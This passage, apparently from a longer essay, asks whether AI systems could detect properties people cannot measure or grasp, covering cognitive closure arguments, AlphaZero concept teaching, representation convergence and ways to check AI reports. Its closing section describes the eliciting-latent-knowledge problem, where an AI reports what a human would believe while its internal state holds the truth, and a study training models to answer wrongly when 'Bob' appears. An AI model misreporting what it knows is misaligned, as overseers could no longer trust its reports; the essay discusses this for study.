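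Nobody has built any of these detectors. In a separate project published in 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind and LIGO trained a program to control the mirrors of the existing detector at Livingston. The control system shakes the mirrors slightly as it steadies them, and the program cut this noise by a factor of 30 or more at some low frequencies.

| Case | What the machine supplied | Who has checked it |
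|---|---|---|
| Videos of moving objects | A new description, partly unexplained | The team, against known physics for the simpler objects |
| Dusty plasma | A more accurate force law | The team, with two estimates of each grain's mass |
| Campi Flegrei | More events of a known kind | The team, which included a seismologist from the observatory that monitors the volcano |
| Hubble archive | New objects, mostly of known kinds | The two astronomers, by eye |
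| Detector designs | New instruments, on paper | The designers, by simulation |
| Control of LIGO's mirrors | A better way to run an instrument | The team, on the real detector |

The last column is the weak part of this record because, in nearly every case, only the people who announced the result checked it. Other groups usually take years to repeat such work.

### Properties that people could not measure

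None of these machines found a physical property that people had no way to measure. The networks in the medical studies could not have done so, because they learned from examples that people had already labeled. Poplin's network, for instance, learned to tell men's retinas from women's using records of each patient's sex. A network trained this way can find a new route to a known fact, sometimes a cheaper or faster one.

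The dusty-plasma network had no labels for the forces, but physicists already measured charge and screening length by other, less accurate methods. The earthquakes at Campi Flegrei shook seismometers that people had installed.

The network's four unexplained numbers for the double pendulum may be an unfamiliar way to write down familiar quantities, though they look more promising for a defender of N4 because no person chose them. The two angles and two speeds already determine how the pendulum will move, apart from small effects such as friction. If the four numbers also determine this, they should be calculable from the angles and speeds, much as a place's distances from two towns can be calculated from its latitude and longitude.

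A machine could give much stronger evidence of an unknown property by making correct predictions that no combination of the known quantities allows. Le Verrier had similar evidence in the orbit of Uranus, which had irregularities that the known planets couldn't explain. The neural network that flags unusual collisions at CMS is used to search for such discrepancies, but it hasn't led to a new particle. If it does, the first sign will be a set of stored collisions that physicists can examine.

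## Whether people could understand what a machine reports

If a network picked out a set of strange collisions, physicists could examine every one and still not know what caused them. The causal-connection argument is that people can receive any signal an AI receives, but receiving a signal doesn't guarantee having the concepts to make sense of it.

For more than fifty years, astronomers had published measurements of Mercury's orbit that they could not explain. In 1859 Le Verrier, who had found Neptune from its pull on Uranus, reported that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. He blamed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that the extra turning follows if mass curves space and time, a concept astronomers had lacked until then.

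Einstein was human, so that concept was always within human reach. A defender of N4, the premise that what an AI registers would stay inaccessible to humans, can reply that other concepts are beyond human reach. On this reading, people could print out the record of a phenomenon, but only an AI could ever understand it.

### Reasons to think human minds are closed

A property is cognitively closed to a mind that can't form the concepts to grasp it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who gave the standard definition in 1989, treated closure as relative to the type of mind, so a property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to people. A closed property needn't be magical or even complicated.

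McGinn's main example was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, which he thought people have no way to grasp. Introspection shows people their consciousness but not the brain, and looking at the brain shows them only shapes and activity in space. McGinn thought inference wouldn't help either, because inferences from what people perceive lead only to more concepts of the same broad kind, as when the behavior of visible objects suggests smaller objects that nobody can see.

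The claim about inference is the weakest part of the argument. Physicists trying to explain ordinary laboratory measurements arrived at the concept of a quantum state shared by two distant particles, which isn't a smaller version of anything in the visible world.

Jerry Fodor argued that any mind with built-in structure can entertain some hypotheses and not others, and he saw no reason to exempt people. Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their abilities. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes but never one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky held that such limits come with ability, because the innate structure that lets a child learn a language so quickly also makes other things unlearnable.

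In *The God Delusion* (2006), Richard Dawkins compared the visible part of the electromagnetic spectrum to a narrow slit in an enormous black garment, and suggested that human imagination is also limited to a narrow range. Brains evolved in what he called Middle World, among medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds. A rock feels solid because a hand can't pass through it, although physicists describe it as mostly empty space. Dawkins left open whether people could train themselves to think beyond Middle World. The rock example suggests that they can, at least partly, since physicists found out what rocks are like.

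The astronomer Rees (2010) writes in *In the beginning* that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond human brains as Einstein's ideas are beyond a chimpanzee. He expects people to reach their limit first with very complex systems, above all the brain. He thinks computers will help, though perhaps by brute force instead of insight. He also expects that whatever witnesses the Sun's end, about six billion years from now, will differ from people as much as people differ from insects. These successors, "organic or silicon-based", might find string theory easy, but Rees expects them to face baffling mysteries of their own.

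### Wolpert's paramecium

Wolpert is mainly interested in truths that people can't even conceive of, unlike the number of cells in his dinosaur, which is merely unknown.

Brain tissue uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, so Wolpert first argues that natural selection should give a species little more thinking ability than it needs to survive. If understanding physical reality takes some ability that was useless on the African savanna, people probably don't have it. He cites human working memory, which holds about seven items, as a sign of how limited the brain's evolved abilities are.

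He adds a statistical argument. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none could fully understand nature. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next one has it is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

With a billion species, the odds that people are the exception are about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this estimate is crude. The same calculation gives the same odds that people would write books or detect neutrinos. People do both, so the calculation fails badly in cases where the answer is known.

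Wolpert's argument about mathematics is more original. The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and every proof is a finite sequence of such strings. Physicists state their theories in mathematics, so those theories are finite strings too. Human language has the same form. Some writers think people are lucky to have a language suited to the laws of nature, but Wolpert wonders whether an ant that could express laws only as scent trails would feel equally lucky.

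Wolpert suggests that mathematics might take other forms for other minds, such as proofs with infinitely many steps, or proofs that vary continuously like the points on a curve. Mathematicians have studied some infinite systems of this kind, but describe them in finite sentences. He says such sentences only refer to the systems and don't let anyone think in them.

Finite strings cannot describe everything. A numbered list can include every possible finite string, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every real number. Most real numbers therefore have no finite description. It is less clear whether physics needs any of them, because every measurement produces a finite number of digits.

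In any case, this argument gives little support to N4. The whole state of a digital computer is a finite string of ones and zeros, so an AI that runs on one shares the limitation. Wolpert mentions the possibility of computers that exceed this limitation, but nobody has built one.

Wolpert's strongest example is the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that can't conceive of a question, let alone answer a scientific one. He asks whether understanding reality might require something as basic as questions and answers that no human could ever imagine, and of which nobody could therefore give an example. He also accepts that his own essay, which consists of finite strings of symbols, might be undermined by truths it can't express.

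Wolpert argues that something inconceivable could have effects that everyone notices, so believing in it is different from believing in undetectable ghosts. Physicists treat the outcome of a quantum measurement as random and the constants of nature as arbitrary, but a more capable mind might be able to explain both.

He thinks people may find out within 50 to 100 years by creating successors, artificial or biological, that can conceive of more than we can, and then asking them. But if he's right about language, the successors could answer "yes, there are things you can't conceive of" and still might not be able to describe those things in a finite string of words.

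### Deutsch, Dennett and minds with tools

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a single machine that, with the right program and enough memory, can carry out any calculation that any other machine of its kind can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the same steps. Deutsch concludes that minds can differ in speed and memory, but no mind can explain things that people are unable in principle to understand.

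Deutsch applies this to Rees's chimpanzee. If people fall short only in speed and memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they fall short in some other way, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. He compares this to believing in magic, because anything in the inexplicable part could affect the part people think they understand.

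That comparison goes too far, because people can fail to understand a few topics and still understand others. Nineteenth-century astronomers couldn't explain Mercury's orbit, but they predicted eclipses accurately.

Deutsch has a better answer to the argument that limited senses mean limited minds. He denies that theories come from the senses at all. A star looks like a small, cold dot, and astronomers didn't learn that it is a vast sphere of glowing gas just by looking harder. In Deutsch's view, people guess at explanations, criticize them and use observations to choose between them. If so, narrow senses make some guesses harder to test but don't restrict what people can guess. The narrowness of Dawkins's slit for the senses would then be no evidence about the slit for the mind.

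Daniel Dennett made a different objection to McGinn and Chomsky in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that electrons don't baffle a monkey, because it doesn't understand questions about them. People do understand the questions that supposedly defeat them, and language lets them form endless new ones. Dennett wanted an example of a question people could understand with an answer they could not. Wolpert's paramecium comparison avoids this challenge because he is worried about things people can't ask about. But that leaves him without an example, while McGinn offered one that critics could examine.

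Dennett later stressed that understanding can be shared. No physicist at a large particle collider understands every part of the experiment, but the collaboration as a whole does.

In a 2017 paper, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry found an ambiguity in McGinn's argument. They distinguished representational closure, in which people can't state a true theory, from psychological closure, in which they can state it but can't grasp it intuitively. They argued that McGinn's evidence supports only the psychological kind. Quantum mechanics illustrates the difference, since physicists can write down its equations and make very accurate predictions but still complain that it makes no intuitive sense.

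They also argued that a mind using tools and language can exceed the limits of an unaided brain. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it on paper. Paper extends thinking here much as a bat detector extends hearing. Wolpert anticipated this argument and suspects that writing and computers have enlarged the abilities people already had without adding new kinds. Both views may be right, since old abilities enlarged by tools have already taken people from counting sheep to understanding curved spacetime.

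### Calculating without understanding

Being able to carry out any computation doesn't guarantee understanding the result. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. With good enough rules, his replies would satisfy a Chinese speaker, but Searle wouldn't understand the messages or his replies. In the same way, a person could work through an AI's program by hand and reach the AI's conclusion without knowing what it meant.

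A defender of Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a kind of computation. If an AI understands something, some program produces that understanding, and a person with enough paper could run it. But the whole system of person, rules and paper might then understand, as some critics said of Searle's Chinese room, while the person still might not. Turing's result shows that people can carry out any calculation an AI can. To show that they can understand it too, Deutsch has to rely on the long record of people explaining things that once seemed impossible to explain, which is impressive evidence but not a proof.

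People also have limited memory and time to take in what a machine reports. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same color. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their computer-generated proof took up 200 terabytes. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human thought, reading it would take about five million years.

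Deutsch can fairly say that nothing here is closed to human understanding. Mathematicians understand the question, the answer and the method, and a short program can check every step. But nobody can take in the proof as a whole, and there may be no shorter one. An AI with enough memory might see why 7,825 is the limit the way a person sees why two odd numbers add up to an even one. That would be a difference of degree, but a person couldn't overcome it within a lifetime, even with more paper to work on.

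### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Researchers can test a modest version of the question by looking for concepts that a machine has and experts lack, then trying to teach those concepts to the experts. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, is a good subject because it plays better than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it had learned to represent many human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game.

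*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that a different chess network diverges from human concepts. The researchers could identify human ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers, which do more to determine its moves. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may just discard whatever no longer affects the choice of move.

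The teaching experiment is by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers. Write z for the list of numbers that part of the network produces for a chess position, and v for a list of weights. The weighted sum v·z then measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for the simplest v that satisfied

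v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the line of play AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ from a line it rejected. (When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the sign.)

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero for each one, using some positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. They chose a version that usually disagreed with the final version about those positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that AlphaZero's own games expressed better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

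Four grandmasters took part, all of whom have held a world title. The published paper doesn't name them, but an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

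| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster called an idea "not natural". The researchers tried to put the concept into words but warned that their description might not capture it.

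The evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, so the players may just have learned to look for odd moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and did not change on three, and the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3.

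The team also selected concepts that another network could learn, so the results don't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. Chess probably made learning easier too, because people invented the game and both the players and AlphaZero could see the whole board. Still, the players learned something from a superhuman system without an explanation in words, which suggests that people can learn at least some of what puts a machine ahead of them.

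### Whether different machines form the same concepts

AlphaZero's concepts might be peculiar to AlphaZero. If very different machines learned the same concepts, that would suggest that the structure of the world leads any good learner, including a person, to them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that visible things are shadows of ideal forms.

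Their main evidence came from comparing networks trained on images with networks trained on text. Take a collection of pictures with captions and choose one pair. The image network lists the k pictures it represents as most similar to the chosen one. The language network lists the k captions it represents as most similar to the chosen caption. If A and B are the two lists, the score is

s = |A ∩ B| / k

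the fraction of items that appear in both. In Huh's tests, more capable language models scored higher.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with different numbers of pairs. With 1,024 pairs and k set to 10, the score was 0.135, an average of 1.35 matches in each list of ten, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. When they searched 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, less than one match per ten lists. Two networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in their larger collections.

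A small collection may contain only one other car, so both networks pick it. In a huge collection, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption that names the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The researchers call the result overlapping Umwelten, using Uexküll's word for the part of the world an animal can sense.

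Other work from 2025 and 2026 disagrees about how much convergence there is.

- *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models trained on molecules, materials and proteins grow more alike as they improve.
- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the effect of network size. As Koepke and colleagues summarize it, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, while agreement about near neighbors survived. Koepke and colleagues think that the surviving agreement is coarse too.
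- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike before training than after it, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Much of their resemblance may therefore come from their shared design.
- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no agreement about what the models are converging on.

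*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that some of these studies conflict because they measure different things. It proves, in a simplified setting, that two networks with different training goals can agree on which of two things is closer to a third but differ on how much closer it is.

For N4, people's concepts matter more than agreement between machines. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the prediction that larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely if brains share the common representation. Any such match would need the same scrutiny that Koepke and colleagues gave to images and text, since it might hold only for broad categories.

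If machines don't converge, people have one less reason to expect an AI's concepts to resemble theirs, but that isn't evidence of closure. Image networks and language networks organize cars differently, yet most people can both recognize a car's pose and read its model name.

### Checking a report nobody understands

A color-blind person can check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in color. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, randomly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether she swapped them. Someone who was bluffing would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore give her excellent evidence that the colors differ, even though she still wouldn't know what the difference looks like.

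Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can question a much more powerful, untrusted system to verify answers to a wide range of problems that the checker couldn't solve alone.

People could test an AI's claim about an unknown property by numbering a set of samples, shuffling them out of the AI's sight and checking whether it gave each sample the same label again. They would also need to rule out trivial clues, such as a scratch on one of the samples.

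Predictions would be a stronger test. Nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, and according to standard quantum theory nobody ever will. If an AI submitted sealed predictions of decay times and kept getting them right, physicists would have to accept that it had detected something missing from their theory, even if its explanation made no sense to them. People might first find evidence of one of Wolpert's inconceivable truths in this way.

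Researchers can also change an AI's internal activity and observe how its output changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. They found the internal numbers that seemed to represent the board and changed them as if one disc had been flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using those numbers to represent the board. The same method could test whether an AI's report about a property depends on the part of the network that responds to that property.

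Independent AI systems offer another check. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to a weaker version of AlphaZero and had another copy of that version study random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy that studied the concepts improved more, which showed that they were useful before any person had tried to learn them. Agreement between two AIs is weaker evidence if they share a design or training data, because they may also share mistakes. Even untrained language models resemble one another, which is a good reason for caution.

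A machine's good record on other tasks is weaker evidence that its report is right than a person's record would be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make, even within one area. They reject the idea that all minds fit on a single scale of intelligence, because there is no neutral way to weigh one ability against another. If they are right, Rees's comparison is somewhat weaker, because it suggests such a scale, with chimpanzees below people and machines above them.

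Strange intelligence makes incomprehensible reports harder to judge. An AI might miscount the chairs in a room and still be right about an unknown property, or solve famous problems in mathematics and still talk nonsense about that property. When people can't follow a report, they can't assume the difficulty lies with them, because the AI may be confused.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI might also register something correctly but report something else. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

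In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal state may reflect the theft, because the AI has modeled everything that happened in the room. But the camera still shows a diamond, so anyone watching the screen will believe the diamond is safe.

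The owners therefore train a second program, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates what the AI has registered would do as well in training as one that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answer whenever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when people are wrong, which is when the owners most need the truth.

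Checking predictions doesn't solve this. The AI predicts the camera's picture correctly in both cases, and the false report that the diamond is safe fits everything the owners can see. A second camera or a scale under the diamond would help, but a clever enough thief or AI could fool those too.

The obvious remedies have weaknesses. The owners could favor the simpler reporter, but a model of human belief might be simpler than a translation of the AI's whole model of the world. They could have better-informed people label harder cases, but the reporter might then learn to output what those people would believe. Christiano and his colleagues considered many such proposals and described how each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these proposals might still work in practice.

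Experiments give some hope that people could understand what a machine reports. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They tried to read the right answer from the models' internal numbers instead of their words. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between honest and dishonest prompts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to develop it. So the models still carried much of the correct information while giving wrong answers.

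The same year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how such searches can go wrong. They examined a method that looks, without labeled answers, for internal patterns that behave consistently, as truth should. When they added a made-up character's opinion to each prompt, the method could pick up that opinion instead of the truth.

In both studies the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell whether they had found what they were looking for. If an AI detected a property that people had no concept of, nobody could write the question or label the answers.
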